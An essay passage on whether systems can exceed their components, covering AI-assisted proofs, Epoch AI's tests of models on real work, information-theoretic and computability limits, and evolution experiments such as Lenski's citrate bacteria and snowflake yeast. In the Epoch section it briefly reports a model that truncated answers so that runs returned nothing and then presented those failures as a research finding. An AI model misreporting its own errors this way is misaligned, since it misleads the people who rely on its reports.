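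The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that move points around using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another map of the same type can undo it. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a map in three dimensions for which this fails. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. One can check it by calculating the stretching factor and confirming that two different points land in the same place. Ashby's doodling child would never find such a map, so besides a good test, the search needed a source of variants that already knew a great deal of mathematics.

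Two results concern the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. An AI proved a weaker form in October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

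The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several separately written programs then checked the proof, including two that have been proven never to accept an invalid proof.

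Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a draft 265-page guide for human readers, derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. Mathematicians are in a similar position to Ashby's designer, who can specify what he wants and recognise it when it arrives without being able to follow how the machine got there.

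These results go beyond what the mathematical community had achieved. Mathematicians had not settled these questions in 80 years in one case and 167 in another, even with all their colleagues, journals and computers. But the comparison is less clear-cut than AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result, because Alpöge is an expert and worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The system that surpassed the community was therefore a mathematician and a model together, drawing on decades of other people's theorems. Some of these problems might also have been solved sooner if more people had worked on them.

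A single proof shows that a system did something once, which doesn't establish a capacity. The 377 results OpenAI released in October are better evidence of one. Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

### Why the same models fail at ordinary work

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of similar models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. None met it on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

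The failures are clearer in an earlier round, which used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in that round, partly because it had removed a chart-making task once a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

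An obvious explanation for the contrast is that some tasks have answers that are easy to check. A computer can check a Lean proof, but no program can determine whether a graphic is clear or a research plan is worth carrying out. Models trained on checkable answers have therefore had far more training on the first kind of task than on the second. In line with this, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

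Checking matters when a model is working as well as when it is learning. If a test can identify a correct proof, a thousand failed attempts use only computing time, and the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. An employee who hands in a report has to get it right at or near the first attempt, which is closer to pass@1. A model that rates its own weaker work above a better version can't compensate by trying more often, because it will keep the wrong attempt.

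But checkability can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to find a new training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The score was objective, but each test was slow and expensive, so the agents could try far fewer variants than AlphaGo Zero could in its millions of games. They may also have been poor at thinking of variants worth trying, and the result does not show which of these limits held them back.

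The standard of success also differs between the two sets of results. One remarkable proof can make news no matter how many attempts at other problems failed, while Epoch requires a model to meet every item on a list. Alpöge also gave several months of guidance, which was more help than Epoch gave its models.

The lack of an automatic check doesn't seem to set a permanent limit either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out and 15.8% for Fable 5, although some of that increase may come from better software around the model.

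## Limits that no arrangement of components removes

Several theorems about information and search hold no matter what tools a system uses. People cite them to argue that a machine cannot exceed what went into it, but most of them limit something other than capability.

### Processing cannot add information about a source

The data-processing inequality concerns a chain of three things. X is a fact about the world, Y is a record of X, and Z is anything that someone produces from Y without looking at X again. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality is

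I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose a witness sees a coin toss and reports it correctly 90% of the time. Her report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. A clerk writes down what she says but mishears one report in ten, so the written record is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A detective who has only the written record cannot name the right side more than 82% of the time, however brilliant he is.

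The information in the whole record sets this ceiling, and it can be much more than the best contributor supplied. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and three judges are each independently right 60% of the time. One judge's answer provides 0.029 bits of information about the truth, and all three answers together provide 0.084. The inequality also doesn't depend on what the recorder understood. Kepler found Mars's elliptical orbit in Brahe's journals without adding any information about Mars to them.

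*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to language models that train on their own output. If nothing else enters this training loop, the model's information about an outside source can only stay the same or fall. Random choices don't help, as Bigelow told Ashby. But outside data or a check against the truth can add information, and so can an environment that the model acts in, according to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026).

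Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that the outside contribution can even shrink towards zero. Suppose each round mixes the model's own output with outside data, whose share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. In an idealised version of this process, the outside share has fallen to 1% by round 99, and only 1% of the model's original error remains. Zenil and colleagues doubt that self-training alone can produce runaway improvement, but they distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from evidence. A machine that ran its own experiments would need no human help but would still be learning about the world.

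### A short description can take a long time to work out

A related bound applies even when there is no outside source. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A billion digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. A program's output is therefore at most about as complex as the program and its input together.

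AlphaGo Zero's trained network consists of millions of numbers, but a much shorter description can specify them all. It needs only the rules of Go, the training program, the starting value of the random number generator and the instruction to run it all. By this measure, the network that beat the champion version of AlphaGo contains hardly more information than the network that began by playing at random. The bound held throughout training, while the program's ability rose from random play to far above the human level. A program that plays perfectly is also short, since it only has to examine every continuation, but Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody could ever run that program to the end.

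High complexity doesn't guarantee ability either. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, but it can't play Go. So the bound applies to von Neumann's machines and their offspring, but it doesn't determine what either can do.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to an assumption behind both measures of information, that the observer has unlimited computing power and could work out all of Go from the rules at once. For an observer with limited time, having the rules of Go is very different from having a network that plays it well. The paper defines epiplexity as the length of the program that best compresses some data within a fixed computing budget, not counting the bits needed for whatever the program cannot predict.

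They tested the idea by training language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. At each step, every cell turns on or off according to its own state and its two neighbours'. The models were trained under three different rules, each only eight lines long. Under one rule the models soon learned everything there was to learn, and under another they made no progress. Under the third they kept improving as they got more computing time, because the rule produces moving patterns that a model can learn to recognise. So computation can create structure that a limited observer can use, though epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, not whether it helps with any particular task.

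In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of the starting row and trained a model to predict the result. To do well, the model had to infer the missing cells, which the program that made the data never did. They compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the culprit first but a reader has to deduce who it was. As with Brahe's journal, predicting a record can require working out more than its author did. But the computing time the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

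*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes training without any natural data. One model writes programs, and a second model learns to predict their output. With more computing time, the second model got better at predicting natural data. It learned to pick up patterns from examples in its input, but it had no way to learn particular facts about the world from this training.

### Logical depth

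In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the work that goes into an object. A string's logical depth is the time a standard computer needs to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. The definition permits descriptions slightly longer than the shortest because a few extra bits might allow a much faster program, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts. *Measuring complexity* (2019) illustrates the trade-off with a protein. A short program could calculate the protein's structure from quantum chemistry, but it would run for a long time.

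| String | Shortest description | Logical depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A million zeros | Short | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Shallow |
| The best move in every Go position | Short | Probably very deep |

The last entry says "probably" because nobody has ruled out a short, fast program for perfect play on the standard board.

Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one quickly, and a random process is very unlikely to, but either can do it slowly. If an ability depends on a deep string, some person or process has to spend the time needed to produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games in training. The law limits how fast such an ability can develop from a simple start, but not how far it can go. Depth is also different from ability, since a computer could spend a century producing a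 deep string that is useless.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, are about averages over all possible problems. Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight settings, and each setting either lights the lamp or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. After someone has tried seven settings, two wirings fit what she saw, one in which the eighth setting lights the lamp and one in which it doesn't. If all 256 wirings are equally likely, no method of predicting the eighth result can be right more than half the time.

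Häggström (2005) gives a simple proof of the no-free-lunch theorem for search in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*. If every function is equally likely, its values at different points are independent. The values a searcher has seen therefore give no information about the rest, and every method that never repeats a test does equally well. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

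François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, there is no such thing as general intelligence. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky answered with a series of coin-predictors. The simplest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one kind of coin and poor for most others. A better one uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

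(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of tails at 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. It can learn the bias of any coin, but it misses patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person soon notices. A person is therefore a more general predictor than the rule, which is more general than the fixed guess.

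If every sequence of tosses is equally likely, this learning doesn't improve predictions. A predictor built on that assumption would still give heads a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row. Yudkowsky argues that our world isn't like that, and that the more general predictors would lose little even if it were. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about one sixteenth of the probability that a constant guess of 50% does, a loss of four bits. If the coin comes up heads 73% of the time, the rule gains more than 150 bits over the constant guess.

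The uniform average also gives nearly all its weight to problems that nobody could learn. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, however long the strings are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data from seemingly unrelated fields are highly compressible. They converted tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones. A single learner biased toward simple explanations can therefore do well on many kinds of problem.

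According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in 2025 that human intelligence only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

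Neither position supports a ceiling at the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues want machines that learn to exceed people at everything important that people do, and they think specialising is how to get there. According to the theorem, the world chess champion does no better than a beginner or a coin toss when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Because the theorem removes the differences in ability between components, it can't show that a whole is unable to exceed them.

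### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. With the engineer Robert Marks, he turned the no-free-lunch theorems into an accounting rule. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, consider a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses out of 100,000 combinations succeed with probability p = 0.00008. The difficulty, −log₂ p, is 13.6 bits. If someone learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability of success rises to q = 0.00256. The improvement, which they call active information, is

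log₂(q/p) = 5 bits

William Dembski and Robert Marks argue that a search can beat blind guessing, on average, only if it has accurate information about the target or the structure of the problem, and that programmers often supply this information without noticing. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they add that finding a good search method is itself a search that requires information.

The arithmetic is right, but active information can come from extra guesses as well as from knowledge that somebody supplied. By Dembski and Marks' own approximation, making Q guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits. A thousand guesses add about ten bits, even if the person guessing knows nothing about the combination.

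Dembski had already used the no-free-lunch theorems against evolution in a 2002 book. Häggström reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. If the fitness of each DNA sequence is as random as the theorems assume, natural selection can do no better than blind search, which would never find a human genome. If fitness is not random in this way, a designer must have arranged it to suit the search.

Häggström rejects both halves. If fitness were random, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Every child is born with dozens of such changes, so no one would survive. In fact, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which lets selection work by small steps. The similarity doesn't need a designer either. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary chemistry explains many of the cases. For example, most single-letter changes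 to human DNA make no noticeable difference because most of the DNA doesn't code for anything. We also have no reason to expect every possible arrangement to be equally likely in nature.

Dembski still defends the principle. *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast *ID the Future* in which he appears, presents it as the claim that a search only redistributes information from existing sources. Even if this is true, it puts no ceiling on capability, because the source can be the environment, as it was for Ashby's learning machine.

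### Limits on what any system can do

Some limits do restrict capability. Turing's 1936 paper showed that certain problems have no method that solves every case. The best-known example, in its modern form, is the halting problem: deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program H could always answer this question correctly.
2. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input.
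3. D then does the opposite. It runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no.
4. Given its own text, D stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Connecting a million computers doesn't let them decide every case of the halting problem, because a single program can simulate them all. A few thinkers, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, believe human minds can do things no computer can, but nobody has found a person who can decide every case.

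Rule 110 updates each cell in a row using only the states of that cell and its two neighbours, yet it is universal, like Minsky's seven-state machine. The physicist Stephen Wolfram concludes in *A New Kind of Science* that the threshold for universality is "remarkably easy to reach". Universal systems still differ in speed, memory and what they have learned, so one can exceed another without computing anything uncomputable.

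Other problems have a solution that takes too long to find. A lock with 100 switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and if there are no clues until it opens, testing them all at a billion tries a second would take 40 trillion years. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time. Many practical problems have clues that a clever method can use, but some provably do not have enough. In 1983 the computer scientist John Michael Robson proved that, for a version of Go on boards of any size, the time needed to work out who would win from a given position with perfect play grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the board. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than people despite this limit, because it can win with imperfect moves as long as they are better than its opponent's.

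A system can also be limited by a lack of observations. The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that intelligence cannot replace data, and that Go is a misleading example because self-play supplies as many games as anyone wants. Its examples include Arctic explorers who starved because they didn't know what the local Inuit knew about hunting and shelter. The data-processing inequality confirms that this limit exists, since no amount of thought can distinguish two possibilities if the records don't. But it doesn't establish how much data a task requires. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky warned against moving from "some experience is necessary" to "a lot of experience is necessary". The limit also changes whenever the system makes a new observation, which a machine can do with instruments such as telescopes.

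Physics limits speed and energy. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum. Its connections carry perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second, which is several million times fewer, though the comparison is rough because one signal is not the same as one erased bit. Nerve signals are more than two million times slower than light. Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest mind would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy, but notes that a limit can be very high, just as a supernova's heat is finite but extreme.

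A universal limit stops a system at the level of its components only where the components have already reached that limit. Two careful children always draw at noughts and crosses, and no machine can beat either of them. No person, committee or supercomputer can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Human ability is the ceiling on tasks like these because nothing better is possible. In Go, the best human players turned out to be far below the limit. The ape-like ancestors of humans were subject to the same mathematical and physical limits, such as the speed of light, and were further from them than we are.

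## How evolution makes new capacities out of old ones

Von Neumann expected most random changes to a machine's instruction to be lethal, and many random changes to genes are lethal too. But organisms with harmful changes leave fewer offspring and those with helpful changes leave more, so a lineage can gradually gain abilities that none of its ancestors had. Birds, for example, descend from dinosaurs that could not fly. Lloyd Morgan celebrated such novelties in his theory of emergent evolution but did not explain them. Biologists now know several ways they arise and have observed some of these in the laboratory.

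### Four routes to a new ability

One route is exaptation, in which a structure gains a function other than the one it evolved for. The lens of an eye needs a transparent protein that stays dissolved at high concentrations. In ducks, one of the main lens proteins is lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that other tissues use to get energy from sugar. The same gene codes for the protein in both roles, but lens cells make far more of it.

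A second route is gene duplication followed by divergence. A DNA copying error can leave an organism with two copies of a gene, and one copy can then change while the other keeps its old function. Most mammals have two kinds of colour-detecting pigment and cannot tell red from green. In an ancestor of the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, the gene for one of these pigments duplicated. The pigment from one copy now responds most strongly to light of about 530 nanometres, and the pigment from the other to about 560. Neither pigment alone can distinguish red from green. The brain does so by comparing their signals, so the ability comes from connecting them, as in the three-unit network.

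Recombination brings together genes from different lineages. An influenza virus carries its genes on eight separate segments, and when two strains infect the same cell, their offspring can have a mixture. The virus that caused the 1968 pandemic had six segments from a human strain and two from a bird strain. Bird strains rarely spread from person to person, and many people were already immune to the human strain. The new virus spread easily, like the human strain, and had a surface protein from the bird strain that most people had never been exposed to.

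Finally, whole organisms can merge into one. Animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which probably descend from both bacteria and archaea, two groups of simpler single-celled organisms. Bacteria that came to live inside another cell became mitochondria, which now supply most of the energy in our cells. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes had mitochondria and reproduced sexually, unlike its free-living bacterial and archaeal ancestors.

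### Evolving a logic function

All four routes are much faster if the steps along the way are useful. Suppose a population has a billion births a day, and a new ability needs two mutations that each arise once in a billion births. Each mutation appears about once a day, but both appear together in one newborn only once in 10¹⁸ births, or about every 2.7 million years. If the first mutation is useful by itself, its carriers can take over the population, and the second then appears in one of them within about a day. If the first is harmful, its carriers usually die out, but occasionally one of their descendants gets the second mutation before that happens.

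Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested how much the steps matter with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. The programs competed for processing time, and each ran faster if it correctly performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs 1 wherever two strings match, which makes it the reverse of the "exactly one" task. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the data.

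Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. Of its 50 instructions, 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. The populations then evolved for as long as the ancestor would take to produce almost 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
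| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. But no particular simpler function was essential. EQU evolved at least once under each of 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of the simpler functions.

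Because the computer recorded every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could trace the exact path to EQU. In the population they studied most closely, that path took 111 genetic steps, of which 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The last mutation changed one instruction and put the rest to a new use.

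The mutation just before that one had disabled a simple function and cut the program's fitness, its expected rate of reproduction, by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting set of instructions. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, it could no longer perform EQU. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. So evolution can pass through a harmful intermediate stage, but in these populations it did so only briefly.

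The researchers anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions had unfairly favored the result, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a fair answer, but the experiment doesn't show how often such a convenient series of rewards occurs in nature. It also shows programs surpassing their ancestor, not their designers, who had written a 19-instruction program for EQU themselves.

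### Bacteria that came to live on citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski also began a much longer experiment with real organisms, starting twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid containing a little glucose and about twelve molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present. It has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene turns on only when oxygen is absent.

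By 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations contained cells that could use citrate weakly. After 33,000 generations citrate users were the majority, and the population had grown several-fold. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divided the change into three stages:

1. **Potentiation:** earlier mutations made it possible for the ability to evolve.
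2. **Actualization:** an accident duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This placed a second copy of the transporter gene beside a genetic switch that works in the presence of oxygen.
3. **Refinement:** later mutations made the ability effective, partly by adding more copies of the new arrangement. One cell line had nine.

The middle stage combined duplication with exaptation, since the transporter protein did not change. The new ability was weak at first. When the researchers put one copy of the arrangement into a cell that was ready for it, its descendants took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. In the main experiment, they would have had only 24 hours between transfers.

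The evidence for potentiation comes from replays. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can revive old bacteria and let them evolve again. They did this with 270 clones from different times in the population's history, each grown from a single cell. Thirteen clones produced citrate users, and all thirteen came from generation 20,000 or later.

Potentiation can itself be a form of exaptation. *E. coli* releases acetate as it consumes glucose, and one mutation in this population helped cells grow on that acetate. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), the same mutation later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction.

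### Why the step took 15 years

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put a single activated copy of the transporter gene into strains from throughout the population's history. They let each modified strain compete with an otherwise matching strain that lacked the copy. The table shows the results for the lineage that eventually used citrate.

| Strains | Effect of the new gene on fitness |
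| --- | --- |
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000–20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000–27,000 | +0.4% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

The first step toward using citrate was therefore probably beneficial from the start, though the early benefit was barely measurable. Many mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a larger advantage, so their carriers would have displaced any early citrate users before further mutations could refine the ability. By generation 10,000, some mutation in the lineage, perhaps one of these improvements, had made importing citrate harmful. By the time later mutations removed the harm, large improvements on glucose had become rare, and an advantage of 2.4% was enough for the first citrate users to survive.

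In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that the ability to use citrate depended on rare earlier mutations. With citrate as the only food, their *E. coli* came to use it within 12 to 100 generations. When they kept the glucose but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. They used a different strain, K12, and argue that Lenski's strain was slow largely because it lacks a working copy of a gene that K12 has.

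The missing gene probably slowed the process, but it doesn't explain why late clones did better than early ones in the replays, since both came from the same defective ancestor. Leon and colleagues point out that when citrate is the only food, cells that can't use it can't grow. Even a weak ability to use citrate is then an advantage, whatever its side effects, and no competitors are getting better at using glucose. The two sets of experiments are compatible if the same step can be easy in one environment and nearly impossible in another.

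The other eleven populations still have not made the change. They may yet do so, because none had lost the transporter gene by generation 50,000. A population that lost the gene could never make the change this way, because it would have no other organism to get the gene from.

### When individuals become parts

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the joining of individuals a central place in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their examples include:

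- separate genes becoming linked in chromosomes
- simple cells combining into eukaryotic cells
- single cells forming animals, plants and fungi
- solitary animals forming colonies with castes that do not breed
- primate groups becoming human societies with language.

In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Such wholes often allow a division of labour, and some transitions brought new ways to store or transmit information. A termite colony can ventilate a mound far larger than any termite.

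Giving up independence is puzzling, because selection favours genes that get themselves copied. Part of the answer is relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others tends to spread if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For cells descended from one fertilised egg r is 1, so any help that does more good than harm can spread. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells that it protects carry the same genes.

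Members also lose abilities that the group makes unnecessary. If a cell reliably gets a nutrient from its neighbours, a mutation that stops it from making that nutrient does no harm, and the cell's descendants then depend on the group. Most of the mitochondria's original genes disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein but have genes for only 13, so they can't survive alone. The cell gained abilities as its mitochondria lost theirs, which suggests that a system's abilities aren't just the sum of what its parts bring to it.

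Eukaryotic cells seem to have arisen only once, while eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the path to humans included at least one "hard step", a step so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Sun will last. In his model the chance of completing n such steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so doubling the time makes four steps about 16 times as likely. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that there may have been no hard steps, and that each change could not happen until conditions on Earth allowed it. Animals, for example, need oxygen, which was scarce for most of the planet's history. The group does not claim to have refuted Carter. With only one history to study, we can't easily tell whether an event was late because it was improbable or because it was impossible earlier.

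### Snowflake yeast

Simple multicellularity has evolved many times, and it can begin quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Single Cells Evolve Large Multicellular Forms in Just Two Years* (2021) describes how William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues spent 60 days repeatedly shaking tubes of single-celled yeast and starting the next culture from whatever settled fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and the yeast soon formed clusters shaped like snowflakes.

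*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (2015) traces snowflake yeast's clusters to one mutation, which stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers. As a cluster grows, the strain on its branches breaks off pieces, which grow into new clusters. Each piece descends from the single cell at its base, so nearly all the cells in a cluster are genetically identical. The cluster's shape alone therefore keeps Hamilton's r, the relatedness between cells, close to 1.

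In 2018 Ozan Bozdag started a longer experiment. Bozdag reports that it has passed 1,500 days and about 7,500 generations. Within 600 days, yeast that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. These clusters were more than 10,000 times as large as the first snowflakes, and their material, once weaker than gelatin, had become as tough as wood.

Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) help to explain this growth in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*. They found that the yeast had doubled its whole set of chromosomes within the first 50 days and kept the extra copies through the next 950, although laboratory yeast usually loses them. Doubling makes the cells larger, which makes the clusters larger too. It may also have drawbacks. Fisher, Buskirk and colleagues (2018) studied 46 populations of ordinary single-celled yeast in *Adaptive genome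 duplication affects patterns of molecular evolution in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, and found that doubling brought an immediate advantage and opened new genetic routes but slowed later adaptation.

As a cluster of yeast cells grows, its surface shrinks relative to its volume, so the cells inside should starve. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) reports that clusters above a certain size avoid this problem. As their cells consume nutrients, they change the density of the surrounding liquid, and this makes the liquid flow and bring in fresh food. No single cell can stir the liquid this way, and the yeast did not need to evolve a special structure to do it.

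Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, found signs that genetically identical yeast can switch at random between two forms, a possible starting point for division of labour. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) studies a different yeast, in which single cells stick to snowflake clusters and sink with them. These cheats grow faster than the cells that form the clusters, so outsiders can exploit a cluster even when its own cells are genetically identical.

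Clusters may not need an advantage of their own to spread. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026), researchers disabled a gene that helps control cell division. Among yeast with this defect, snowflakes outcompeted single cells even though nobody selected for fast settling. The clusters may have spread as a side effect of something else the snowflake mutation does.

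These experiments make the first step towards multicellularity look easy, but yeast descends from multicellular fungi and may have kept some genes that make the step easier. The experiments provide less evidence about the later steps. After thousands of generations, snowflake yeast is still much simpler than an animal with organs.

### Complexity without improvement

Some biologists doubt that added complexity usually brings any benefit. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) reviews a theory that Arlin Stoltzfus published in 1999. Suppose protein A works well alone but happens to stick to protein B. A mutation then damages A, but B holds A in shape, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. A now needs B. If ten possible mutations would deepen this dependence and only one would undo it, the system will probably get more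 complicated, even though it does nothing new.

A pump in fungal cells seems to have evolved to need an extra part to do the same job. It includes a ring of six proteins, which come in two kinds in most eukaryotes and three in fungi. The third kind arose by duplication, after which the two copies each lost the ability to fill some positions in the ring. Researchers reconstructed the ancestral protein and found that it could do the work of both. The same sort of duplication had a very different result in our ancestors, giving them a new kind of colour vision.

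Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025) argue in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* that the same process can make behaviour more complex. No one knows how much of life's complexity arose this way.

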